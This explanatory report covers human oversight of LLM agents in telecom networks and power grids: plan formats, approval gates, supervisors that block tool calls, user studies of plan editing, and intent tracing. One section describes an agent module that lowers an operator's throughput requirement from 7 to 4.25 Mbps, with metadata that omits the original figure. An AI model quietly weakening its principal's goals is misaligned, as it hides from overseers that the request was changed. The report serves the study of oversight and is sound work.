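# Human oversight of LLM agents in telecom networks and power grids: inspecting plans, tracing intent and stopping actions before they run

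## What LLM agents do in telecom networks and power grids, and where a person can step in

Large language model (LLM) agents are programs in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling other software. Telecom operators have begun to use them to monitor equipment, find faults and propose repairs, and power grid companies have begun to do the same more cautiously. A few also let the agents carry out the repairs. Human oversight means that a person can read an agent's proposed action, see which parts of the system it would affect, and stop or change it before it runs. Because so many people share the same equipment, one wrong routing command or switching order can cut off many thousands of customers before an engineer has seen it.

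### The equipment under control

*LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) divides a telecom network into radio access, transport, core and edge. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. The transport network carries the phones' traffic through routers and the links between them. The core network keeps track of subscribers and sets up their sessions, and edge sites are computing facilities close to the customers.

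A router reads the destination of each packet of data and forwards the packet over one of its links. The router's configuration, a list of settings, determines which link it uses and which traffic it refuses. Many operators also run a central controller that holds a map of the transport network and computes paths across it. The controller accepts requests from other programs, so an agent can request a new route without logging in to individual routers.

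The RAN has its own controllers, which differ mainly in speed. *MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work in Open RAN, a family of open standards for radio equipment. A near-real-time controller works in loops of 10 milliseconds to one second and handles matters such as interference between cells. A non-real-time controller works in loops of a second or longer and sends policies to the faster one. A person cannot approve a decision that must be made within 10 milliseconds, but can approve the policy under which the fast controller makes thousands of such decisions.

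The corresponding place in a power grid is the control room, where operators forecast demand, schedule and dispatch power stations, and restore service after faults (Choi, 2026, *Control Room of the Future*). They receive measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from substations and carries commands back. Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line the way data can be routed. Before they switch anything, they therefore run a power-flow solver, a simulator that calculates from physical laws what each line would carry.

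Much of the interest in agents comes from the heavy workload of grid operators. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, puts the number of alarms at 1,000 an hour. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes operators who must start, set up and interpret studies by hand across several software platforms.

### Agents, tool calls and plans

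Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) call a system agentic in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* if it maintains state across steps, selects tools or actions, and executes plans of several steps, possibly with human approval at selected stages. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a power-flow solver or a command that changes a router. In a tool call, the model writes a tool's name and input values, and other software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then reasons about the result and makes the next call.

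The language model only produces a request, and a separate program with the necessary credentials carries it out on the router. Most of what engineers can do to control an agent depends on this separation, because they can build the program to reject requests.

Some tools only read, while others produce side-effect actions, which change the network, start a process or send a notice. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority as a triple, written in simplified notation as A = (R, W, G). R is the set of tools the agent may use to read, W is the set it may use to write, and G is the set of gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rules for undoing a change. Two agents with the same language model can have very different triples. If W is empty, the agent cannot alter a setting, but it can still mislead an engineer. Bilal and colleagues also separate the right to draft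 a change from the right to apply it, so an agent may be able to write a complete new configuration but not install it.

The operator gives the agent an intent, which is a goal stated without settings. For example, one prompt for MX-AI, a research system for radio networks, is to guarantee 10 megabits per second for one service from six to seven in the evening. Ameur and colleagues list five stages in the life of an intent: capturing the requirement, translating it into configurations, resolving conflicts with other requests, activating the result and monitoring whether it holds. A plan is the ordered list of actions the agent proposes to meet the intent, before any of them runs. Engineers can first try a plan on a digital twin, a software model of the real network.

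Language models write wrong numbers as fluently as right ones. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a division of labour in which the LLM interprets the request and plans the task, a trusted solver does every calculation, and a separate verification gate compares the result with physical and operational limits before an operator sees it.

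### Moving traffic off a congested link

In an invented example, routers A and B share a link that can carry 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and evening traffic has pushed it to 92. A second path runs through router C. Its two links have the same capacity, and A–C carries 50 Gb/s while C–B carries 58. Under the company's rule, no link should carry more than 80 Gb/s.

1. The engineer states the goal: bring A–B below 80 until midnight, and leave hospital and emergency lines where they are. The goal is the first thing a person can change, and it deserves care. "Fix the congestion" would also permit the agent to slow customers down.

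2. The agent reads. It calls tools that return link loads, the network map and a list of recent changes. Nothing in the network has moved yet. The engineer can correct an outdated figure or withdraw the agent's access to a source.

3. The agent proposes a plan: change the routing policy on router A so that 30 Gb/s bound for certain destinations travels through C, watch the links for 15 minutes, and restore the old policy at midnight. The engineer can edit any of this, for instance by choosing other destinations.

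4. Software outside the agent checks the plan. It calculates new loads of 62 on A–B, 80 on A–C and 88 on C–B. The last figure breaks the rule, so the plan goes back. The agent's second version moves 20 Gb/s and yields 72, 70 and 78, which passes. People act at this point mostly in advance, by setting the limits, though an engineer can also demand a further test on the digital twin.

5. A named engineer approves, changes, rejects or defers the plan. Suppose she knows that a repair crew will disconnect C–B at ten o'clock, and that nobody has entered the job in the database the agent read. She approves the change until half past nine.

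6. The controller sends the new policy to router A. This is the first side-effect action in the chain. If the plan moves the traffic in portions of 5 Gb/s, the engineer can halt it between portions.

7. Monitoring software watches link loads and lost packets. The engineer can order a rollback, meaning a return to the previous policy, or the software can trigger one when losses pass a threshold.

If a person stops the agent at any of the first five steps, the network stays as it was, still congested. From the sixth step on, a person can only limit or reverse effects that customers may already have felt.

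Published accounts of these chains differ on step 5. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent that proposes a traffic shift after a service slows down. Every write action must pass policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, and approvals are also among the gates they list. NVIDIA's *What Are Autonomous Networks?* describes simulation, execution, monitoring and automatic rollback, with no human decision between the test and the change.

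### Why this is harder than office software

A bad policy on router A affects everyone whose traffic crosses it, including people with no connection to the original request. The first plan in the example would have moved the congestion onto C–B, whose users had no problem until then. In a grid, when one line fails, its power shifts at once to the others and may overload them. Rojas and colleagues warn that missing a violation in a contingency study, which tests the loss of a line or a power station, can lead to damaged equipment or blackouts. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can also accumulate from one iteration of an agent's loop to the next and pass from agent to agent.

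Rollback can't undo all the harm a bad change causes. Restoring a configuration may take seconds, but it does not restore an emergency call that dropped in the meantime, and a bad routing change can cut the connection engineers need to send the correction. Even a correct new configuration can cause harm while it is being deployed. Bilal and colleagues stress that the hard part of a network change is often deploying it without temporary violations or disruption.

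Waiting for human approval, however, can take too long. An overloaded line may leave a grid operator only minutes to act, and an evening traffic peak may be over before a busy engineer opens the request. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues worry that even the seconds a language model needs could delay emergency procedures such as recovery from a cell outage, and a human decision usually takes longer. Requiring approval for every action therefore makes some outages last longer than necessary, so designers have to decide which actions justify the delay.

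### What runs in live networks

MX-AI is a research system that acts on real radio equipment, and its results are easy to misread. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues connected a group of LLM agents to an indoor 5G testbed with one base station and three user devices. A routing agent sorts each request, a monitoring agent answers questions about the network, and a deployment agent turns commands into policies, which the management software relays directly to the network. The test had 40 questions and 10 control actions, such as creating a network, deleting a terminal or changing the throughput of a slice (a share of the network reserved for one service). With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system scored 4.1 out of 5 on the questions, got all 10 actions right and took 8.8 seconds on average.

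Ten correct actions out of ten is weak evidence, because an agent that failed one action in four would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. The measure also records whether the change matched the request, not whether it was safe, so an agent that deletes the wrong network because an engineer mistakenly told it to would get full marks. A small model that scored only 1.9 on the questions also got all ten actions right, so carrying out commands correctly is little evidence that a model understands the state of the network. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues call for guardrails and human review to keep unsafe commands out of the RAN.

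Commercial telecom networks have gone further with agents than the research might suggest. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes an industry whose agents analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and which hopes to let them act without people in the longer term. This seems right as a general picture, but at least one large operator has already gone further.

Deutsche Telekom (2026) has run its RAN Guardian Agent in Germany since November 2025. At the launch, the company described three components. One searches online directories and social media for public events, a second estimates whether nearby antennas can cope and recommends measures, and a third carries out those measures by reallocating resources or adjusting configurations, then documents the outcome. The company reports more than 100 automatic remediation actions at Christmas markets in the first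 month. It describes no step at which a person approves an action, although engineers may well have set the range of permitted actions beforehand. During the 2026 carnival season, the agent checked 611 mobile sites in advance, and only five reached peak load and needed adjustment. People could review that few changes, so the case for leaving them out has to rest on speed.

By contrast, NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026) describes agents in Japan that analyse traffic and alarms from more than a million devices, locate suspected faults and recommend actions to maintenance engineers. The agents have been live since 4 February 2026, and DOCOMO reports that response times for complex failures fell by more than half. If that figure holds, much of the time saving comes from diagnosis, and an operator can get that saving without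 giving the agent any write access.

Verizon falls somewhere between them. Verizon's *Architecting autonomy* describes a pilot whose agents change configurations, reset network elements, or open a high-priority ticket when a problem needs a person. Verizon also limits the agents' scope and requires their actions to be traceable and reversible, according to Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network* (2026). Rule-based scripts, with no language model involved, made the more than 70 million configuration changes that the same article mistakenly links to AI agents, Verizon's technology chief, Yago Tenorio, said in Fierce Network's *Verizon*. The 90-second repair of a Manhattan outage that Verizon often shows was a simulation.

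Telefónica's use of agents is the closest to the rerouting example. Its agents forecast congestion and adjust routing policies automatically, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. This is a trade-press account rather than Telefónica's own, so it is weaker evidence about who approves which actions.

### What runs in grid control rooms

LLM agents have less direct control in power grids than in telecom networks. The best-known case is Genie, a set of agents for handling outage requests that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, began to pilot in 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the agents automate routine analyses and make recommendations to operators in real time. CAISO tested each agent separately and made the full rollout depend on whether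 the tool shortened reviews without reducing reliability, according to Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. In Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion in April 2026, an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis and does not intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026). NLR's eGridGPT, which combines language models with digital-twin simulation, also supports operators' decisions and leaves the action to them.

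Despite this caution, operators let some automated systems act on their own. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, uses an AI tool that fully automatically selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, while operators keep an overview (Swissgrid, 2026). Swissgrid does not present the tool as an LLM agent. Like Verizon's scripts, it does one kind of job, which engineers can study before they switch the tool on. An LLM agent may put together a new sequence of actions for each request, so earlier tests do not establish whether its current plan is sound.

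Bilal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the literature, finding fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. Utilities have a more basic problem. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, one expert told Wilden (2026) that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

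## Putting the agent's plan in a form an engineer can check

A utility that cannot reconstruct its agent's past actions will find it just as hard to judge what the agent is about to do. Much depends on the plan's format, because an engineer can approve only what she can see, and every common format leaves out something she may need.

### Four ways to show a plan

Free text is the easiest form to produce. *GridMind* (2025) describes an assistant for power-system studies that takes a typed request, plans a short sequence of steps, runs the solvers and replies without showing the engineer its plan. The network configuration agent in Lin, Zhou and Yu's *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) shows its intermediate steps in plain language, asks the user about missing details, and presents the finished configuration for review after automatic checks.

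Prose can explain clearly how the agent interpreted the goal and why it chose one route over another, but it conveys little else well. For example, "Shift some evening traffic from A–B to the path through C, and put it back at midnight" doesn't specify how much traffic will move, which destinations are affected, or whether the agent has scheduled the return or only intends to make it. The model also writes the prose separately from the commands, so the two may not match.

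Wen and Chen (2025), in *X-GridAgent*, add some structure. Their system for grid studies splits a request into a chain of tasks, each pairing a server (a bundle of related tools) with an objective. Asked to find the three most heavily loaded lines in a standard test grid and to check what happens if each one fails, it plans three tasks:

1. PowerFlow: calculate the flows.
2. Retrieval: pick out the three lines.
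3. Contingency: disconnect each line in turn and report violations.

A reviewer can see the order of the work and which program does each part, but not the tools or their input values, because the system chooses those only during execution. It runs a tool, has the language model judge whether the result meets the objective, and tries another tool if it does not. The reviewer is therefore approving objectives, not specific actions. One of the eight servers changes loads and voltage limits and adds or removes lines, so a single harmless-looking objective could allow many different changes. In X-GridAgent these edits affect only a simulation, so the worst result is a spoiled study. On a live network, a plan in this format would leave out the commands the reviewer most needs to check.

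An agent can write its plan as a list of typed actions, each naming a tool and its arguments. Software can then reject any action whose arguments have the wrong type. *PowerChain* (Badmus, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives a full example for a question about voltages on a Vermont feeder, a local line that supplies customers, at ten o'clock on 22 March 2025. The agent's answer consists of nine calls, which fetch meter readings, estimate solar output, load the network, build and solve a model, and check the voltages. The date, the feeder's name and the coordinates all appear as values, so an engineer who knows the feeder can spot a wrong one. The list doesn't show which calls depend on which. For example, the agent could fetch the meter readings before or after estimating solar output, but it can't usefully check the voltages until the solver has run.

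Badmus and colleagues store that information as a workflow graph. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, and each arrow means that one call must finish before another starts. A reviewer who doubts the meter readings can follow the arrows to find every result that depends on those readings.

Missing steps are common. In *PowerDAG*, a successor system, Badmus and Pandey (2026) address silent failures. If the agent skips an update and calls the power-flow solver directly, the solver reports success but returns figures for the wrong state of the grid. They label every tool as read or write, and test the labels by comparing the state of the system before and after a call. For each tool *n*, an expert-verified rule lists the write tools that must run first, N_req(*n*). A supervisor program outside the language model allows a call only if N_req(*n*) ⊆ N_exec, where N_exec is the set of tools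 that have already run. Otherwise it blocks the call, leaves the system unchanged, and returns advice to the agent.

The supervisor had to give such advice at least once in 78.8 percent of runs across ten language models. PowerDAG still completed 98 percent of its 150 test queries with the best of them, GPT-5.5, so a task can still succeed after calls are blocked. But a reviewer should not assume that a plan is in the right order just because every step looks sensible. The rule also requires only that a tool has run at some point, so it wrongly accepts an update that ran before a later edit.

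Neither system's graph is ready for human approval as it stands. PowerDAG chooses its calls one at a time, so the complete graph exists only when the run is over. PowerChain writes the whole graph first, but tests it by running it and accepts it if no tool returns an error. That is reasonable for a desk study, but testing a plan by running it on a router could cause the accident that the approval step should prevent.

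A reviewer also cannot judge the graph by comparing it with the usual procedure. On PowerChain's hard tasks, GPT-5 reached the right numerical result in 80 percent of runs, but its calls matched the experts' sequence in only 34 percent. An unfamiliar plan may still be good, so the reviewer has to read it to find out.

The last form is a diff, which shows the old and new versions of the configuration lines that will change. It is the closest of the forms to what the router will actually hold, but the reader has to know what the lines do. Lin and colleagues give the example of a path that should use links marked red and avoid links marked blue. Juniper's configuration language does this with the words "include" and "exclude", and treats several included colours as alternatives. Cisco's uses a pattern of bits and a mask, and requires all of them to match. A reviewer comparing the two texts could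 easily conclude, mistakenly, that they express the same policy.

A diff also leaves out the unchanged lines that determine what the changed ones do. Lin and colleagues estimate that even a simple switch has more than 150 settings, and a modest network of eight switches has over 1,000. A diff doesn't show timing either, and it misses actions that change no configuration, such as resetting a device.

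### The rerouting plan in two forms

Take the plan to relieve the congested link between routers A and B by sending 20 Gb/s through router C. Suppose that this traffic goes to a set of addresses called group 4. As a list of typed actions, the plan might look like this:

| Step | Action | Arguments | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_loads | links: A–B, A–C, C–B | read |
| 2 | set_next_hop | router: A; destinations: group 4; next hop: C; portions: 5 Gb/s | write |
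| 3 | watch_links | links: A–B, A–C, C–B; duration: 15 min; alarm above: 80 Gb/s | read |
| 4 | restore_policy | router: A; version: before step 2; time: 00:00 | write |

The same plan as a configuration comparison, in a simplified notation where a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

```
  Router A, evening policy
    group 1      via B
    group 2      via B
    group 3      via B
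-   group 4      via B
+   group 4      via C
    hospitals    via B
    emergency    via B
```

From the list, the engineer can see that the change is temporary, made in stages, and followed by monitoring, but not whether hospital traffic stays where it is. She can see that at a glance in the comparison, which doesn't show that the change is temporary.

Neither view shows the expected load on C–B, the figure that ruled out the agent's first attempt, or the repair crew that will disconnect C–B at ten o'clock. Both also rely on the name "group 4", so if a colleague had added a clinic's addresses to that group last week, the list and the comparison would look the same. A good approval screen therefore combines a sentence or two explaining the purpose, the actions with their values, the changed lines, and the calculated loads.

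### An internet draft for the operator's review

*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) covers the whole path from the agent's data to the operator's decision. It is an internet draft, sent as an individual submission for discussion in the Network Management Research Group. It is dated 1 July 2026 and expires on 2 January 2027 unless its authors renew it. They present it as a framework for research, not a specification, and its capitalised "MUST" is not binding.

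Devices often report readings in fields with no explanation, which a language model can misread. A telemetry module therefore first adds a description to each field, taken from manuals and from the device's YANG model. YANG is a language for defining which settings a device has and what values each may take. The agent then retrieves the operator's own documents and drafts a configuration. Cui and colleagues want the system to record the version and time of every document it retrieved, along with the model and prompt it used, so that an operator can later find out what a recommendation was based on.

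The configuration must pass two checks before the operator sees it. First, it must be valid under the YANG model, which catches errors such as a missing field or a word where a number belongs. Second, it must stay within the agent's permissions. Each agent has its own user account, with rules on what it may create, read, update, delete or execute. If the configuration fails, a feedback module tells the agent why and the agent tries again.

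The agent's first rerouting plan, which would have put 88 Gb/s on C–B, could pass both checks because it was well formed and included no forbidden actions. Cui and colleagues warn that a syntactically valid recommendation can still be unsafe if it rests on stale data or ignores a maintenance window. They list simulation as one of the remedies but don't require it before a recommendation enters the approval queue.

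The configuration comes with a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100. The system lowers the score when live data are incomplete and records the reason. The draft gives no method for calculating the score, so an 85 might mean that 85 of 100 similar plans worked, or only that the model produced the number 85. Cui and colleagues concede that "confidence scores alone are insufficient for network-management decisions". They call for research on how to present the uncertainty of the model, the uncertainty of its data, the state of validation and the operational impact. This seems right. "The reading for C–B is 40 minutes old" is more useful to an engineer than a score of 70, because she can get a new reading.

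The operator also receives a structured rationale that lists the factors behind the recommendation, such as high delay or a breach of a service agreement. She can compare these factors with her own data. It is harder to establish whether they actually produced the recommendation, because the model also generates the rationale.

The projection of what happens if nobody acts may be the most useful item on the screen, and it is easy to overlook. In the draft's example, packet loss would rise by a stated percentage within a stated time. For the congested link, the projection might show A–B staying near 92 Gb/s, below its capacity of 100 Gb/s, until the evening peak ends. An engineer who reads that knows she has time to call the repair crew. The figures should come directly from solver results, not from the model's wording.

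The engineer can then approve, reject, modify or defer the plan. The audit record holds the time, the agent's identifier, input and output, the engineer's decision, the type of operation and the command that finally ran. A later passage adds a risk level, based on factors such as the scope of the change and how often operators have had to reverse similar changes.

The machine-readable data model in the appendix does not match this description. It lets the operator approve, modify or reject, but not defer. It has fields for the task, the generated configuration, the confidence score, the operator, the action, any modified configuration and the time, but none for the rationale, the no-action projection, the risk level or the executed command. A team that built its database from the appendix would record the score, which the draft calls insufficient, without most of the information that should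 accompany it.

### Editing a plan before it runs

A reviewer who chooses "modify" helps write the plan, and some systems involve her earlier. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. If a request is unclear, the lead agent asks a question. It then shows its plan as steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. The plan runs only after the user presses the accept button or types "accept".

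Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for plans because fewer people could read a Python program, even though it could express far more. They expect joint planning to clear up ambiguous requests and add knowledge that the agent lacks. In their example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells it. Similarly, the engineer knows about the repair crew and the agent does not.

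They also hope that a user who has helped write the plan can watch its execution less closely. Relying on this is risky in a network, because agreeing on the plan's wording does not determine which commands the agent will run.

Any plan an engineer edits should go through the same checks again. Suppose the engineer raises the diverted traffic from 20 to 25 Gb/s. The load on C–B becomes 83, above the company's limit of 80, and the earlier check no longer applies. Cui and colleagues store the operator's modified configuration but describe no second validation of it.

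### What happened when people edited plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether editing the agent's plan helps. They analysed results from 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent's plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

He et al. compared four groups of 60 to 64 people, varying whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they supervised its execution. Those who supervised approved or corrected each action, while the others let the agent run alone. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. A participant's judgment counted as correct if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Each range below covers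 the groups with and without supervised execution.

| Task | Score, no editing | Score, with editing | Judged rightly, no editing | Judged rightly, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% | 13–27% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% | 17–20% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% | 7–10% |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% | 80–90% |
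| Flight booking (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% | 82–90% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 75–85% |

Editing improved one flawed plan out of three. In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step, but the software turned each step into exactly one action, so it dropped one of the transactions. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, while 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did. The credit card plan did not change significantly, and the repair plan got worse.

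All three correct plans also scored lower after editing, partly because a plan with full marks can only go down. But the harm was real in the alarm task, where correct results fell from 89–95 percent without editing to 75–82 percent with it.

Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed one. Editing made no significant difference to how well people's trust matched the quality of the plan, except in the alarm task, where the match became worse. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans looking plausible, since every plan had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of the request. Typed lists and workflow graphs also look tidy, so a more technical format may not protect an engineer from the same mistake.

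In 717 cases the plan had full marks, but 235 of those still ended in a wrong result. In almost half of the failures the agent picked the right action but gave it a wrong value, and in nearly as many it produced no valid action. What the agent ran therefore differed from the text people had approved. He et al. suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step of the plan, which would also have exposed the missing currency transaction.

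Supervising the agent's actions helped more consistently than editing its plan, though the gain was significant only for the Japan trip. Among people who used the plan for that trip unedited, correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent when they could intervene, because some noticed that the agent had picked an itinerary that broke the instructions.

These participants were not engineers, and GPT-3.5-turbo was far weaker than the models available in 2026, so we should not assume the same error rates in a control room. An engineer may also edit her own network's plans more skilfully than a stranger edits a travel booking. Engineers seem more likely to share the participants' readiness to trust a neat plan, and an approval prompt with too little information would give them even less reason to doubt it.

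*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines two other aids, explanations and revisions. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planner that is always correct, and others came from GPT-4o. The researchers made sure that half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. Participants judged two plans of each kind. On average, they judged 1.52 out of 2 correctly when they saw GPT-4o's plans alone and 1.76 when they also saw an explanation, a significant improvement.

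However, the explanations make the method look better than it is, because the researchers wrote them by hand and each one told participants whether the plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it. Surprisingly, participants still got about one plan in eight wrong.

When participants could instead choose a step and have the model rewrite the plan from there, they judged 1.38 out of 2 correctly on average. Their trust nevertheless averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, against 3.85 for the unrevised planner. Neither difference was statistically significant, as expected with so few participants. Chen and colleagues suspect that being able to revise the plan led participants to believe the planner would correct itself, although the same model wrote the new version. A control room with a "revise" button should treat each revision as a new, unchecked plan.

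### A checklist for the plan view

| What the view must contain | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The operator's goal in the original words, next to the agent's reading of it | The agent ends the congestion by slowing customers down, and nobody notices that the goal has shifted |
| Every action, with its tool and final argument values | The text promises two transactions and the software carries out one, or the right command goes out with a wrong value |
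| A read or write label on each action | The reviewer skims past the one command that changes the network |
| The order of the actions and what each depends on | A solver runs on a model that nobody has updated, and reports success |
| The configuration before and after, including protected settings that stay the same | A policy change moves hospital or emergency traffic along with the rest |
| The calculated effect on every link or line involved, next to its limit | The plan relieves A–B and overloads C–B |
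| The source and age of the data, with known gaps | The agent routes traffic over a link that a crew is about to disconnect |
| The checks that ran, and the version of the plan they ran on | An edited or revised plan goes ahead on the strength of an old result |
| What will happen, and by when, if nobody acts | The reviewer approves in a hurry when she had hours, or defers when she had minutes |
| The end time, the conditions for stopping and the way back | A change for one evening is still in place the next morning |

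## Tracing an intent to the modules and settings that carry it out

A plan view can contain every item on that checklist and still not show how the goal at the top leads to the changed line on router A at the bottom, so the engineer has to work that out herself. A trace shows the steps in between, and engineers can build one starting from either the goal or the changed line.

Forward tracing goes from an intent to the smaller goals within it, called sub-intents, then to the module responsible for each one (such as a controller or a block of router configuration), and then to the settings that module changes. Backward tracing starts from a single setting to find which requirement depends on it and how far the setting could change before that requirement failed.

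For the congested link between routers A and B, a forward trace might look like this:

| Sub-intent | Module | Setting or action |
|---|---|---|
| Bring A–B below 80 Gb/s | Routing policy on router A | Next hop for group 4 changes from B to C |
| Leave hospital and emergency traffic where it is | Routing policy on router A | No change; both lines stay via B |
| End at midnight | Scheduler in the central controller | Restore the old policy at 00:00 |

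An empty cell in the last column would mean that the plan had missed part of the goal. If the plan changed a setting that appears in no row, the agent would be doing something nobody requested. The table doesn't show whether group 4 covers more addresses than the goal needs, so that has to be checked by backward tracing.

### From a request to a radio setting

Radio networks provide the most detailed examples of forward tracing, because several controllers stand between a request and the antenna. *ORION* (Machado, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly short chain for setting up a slice. An engineer types a request, and a language model uses it to fill in a standard booking form with fields such as throughput, delay, service area and duration. An rApp, a program on the non-real-time controller, turns the form into a policy. An xApp, a program on the faster controller, turns the policy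 into quotas of resource blocks, the small units of radio capacity that a base station shares among its users. An engineer can compare each stage's output with the output of the stage before.

Machado and colleagues describe intent-handling software that keeps a dependency graph, which links each intent to its policies and to the controller actions beneath them. When one target changes, the software can update only the policies that depend on it. An engineer could use the same links to find which intent produced a policy she doesn't recognise. Their evaluation covers policy creation, tool use, cost and delay, so it provides no evidence on how complete such a graph would be.

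Soliman, Refaey and colleagues (2026), in *IntAgent*, trace a request through a simulated core network. The operator wanted 20 percent more data rate for a streaming slice between 4:27 and 4:30 on weekday afternoons. The agent wrote a seven-step plan: find the slice's records, look up its configuration, check feasibility, calculate the new rate, schedule the change, verify it and report back. The request resulted in a new maximum bit rate for every session in the slice. Soliman and colleagues report that their small, 8-billion-parameter model hallucinated regularly, so an engineer needs the log of tool calls as well as the plan.

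At the equipment maker Ericsson, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, divide the work among three agents, called the interpreter, the optimizer and the controller. In one of their examples, an operator wants as much total throughput as possible in a cell, with best-effort service for ordinary broadband users and 99.99 percent reliability for critical traffic. The system handles it as follows:

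1. The interpreter, which runs on a small language model, splits the request into its two services.

2. It picks a control function that can affect the result. Here it picks link adaptation, which decides how densely to pack data into the radio signal. Dense packing carries more data, but more packets fail.

3. It writes an optimisation template with one objective and a list of constraints. In mathematical form, the template means: maximise *k*₀(*x*), subject to *k*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ or *k*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *b*ᵢ for each constraint *i*. Here *x* is a possible choice of controller settings, each *k* is a measured quantity such as throughput or error rate, and *b*ᵢ is a limit.

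4. The optimizer searches for a weight between 0 and 1 for each service. A weight near 0 makes the controller cautious, and a weight near 1 makes it aggressive. In simulation, the weights settled near 0 for the critical traffic and near 0.45 for broadband.

5. The controller uses these weights to make a new decision every millisecond or faster.

An engineer can trace this request as far as the two weights. Below that level, the controller makes a thousand or more decisions a second, which she can review only in aggregate, through error rates and throughput.

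To make the choice in step 2, the interpreter must know what each control function can do. In *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks*, Demirel, Wang and Soldati (2026) describe a later version of the design where each function publishes a machine-readable description of its scope, its parameters, the quantities it can influence and its speed. If no function in one part of the network can meet an intent, the interpreter passes a sub-intent to another part. They leave implementing and testing optimisation across several parts to future work, so tracing a request that spans radio, transport and core has not yet been tested.

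### What the template records, and how it can drift

Each constraint in the template specifies a service, a measured quantity, an aggregation method, a scope, a unit, an operator and a threshold. "Minimum user rate above 7 Mbps" becomes throughput, minimum, per user, megabits per second, at least, 7. A template that applied the same figure to the cell average would look almost identical, but would let the users with the worst signal fall far below 7 Mbps.

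A separate metadata block holds the template's history. In the February design, it records which model created the template and when, the period over which the system averages its measurements, and the event that led to the latest revision. It also includes a log that software can add to but not rewrite. The November design adds the intent's origin, owner, scope, priority and validity period, and whether the system has split it into sub-intents. These fields let the interpreter distinguish an outside request from one that another module has delegated or revised.

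The log matters because the system can change what the operator requested. One intent specifies at least 7 Mbps for streaming users whenever possible. In Demirel and colleagues' worked example, 60 percent of recent measurements fell short and the average was 6.92 Mbps. A second language model recommended lowering the threshold. Ordinary code then calculated the reduction, 7.00 − 6.92 = 0.08 Mbps, checked it against limits on how far and how often the threshold may move, and logged the old value, the new value and the reason.

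The new target matches what the network was already delivering. A single step of 0.08 is harmless, but a series of them could gradually weaken a requirement. The November article's example of a revised template, for a similar request, has a threshold of 4.25 Mbps, 39 percent below the requested 7 Mbps. In that simulation, relaxing the requirement raised the cell's total throughput by 7.0 percent but weakened the guarantee to streaming users. The example's metadata lists the same module as origin, owner and reviser and omits the original figure, so an engineer who saw only the metadata couldn't tell that the original request was for 7 Mbps.

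Demirel and colleagues let the owner of an intent specify which requirements a lower module may relax, under what conditions and by how much. Operators should use this option, and the trace should keep each requirement's original value beside the current one.

### How often the translation is right

Everything further down a forward trace depends on the template. If the interpreter misunderstands the request, each later link can be correct and the network will still do the wrong thing. The February paper tests this step on 1,000 synthetic requests, with a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct:

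| Model | Valid form | Objective right | Constraints right | Whole template right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 45.0% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

"Valid form" counts templates with the required structure, whatever values they contain. "Objective right" counts those that match the reference answer on what to maximise or minimise. "Constraints right" counts those whose complete set of constraints matches the reference, including every quantity, operator, threshold and scope. A template counts in the last column only if its objective and all its constraints are right.

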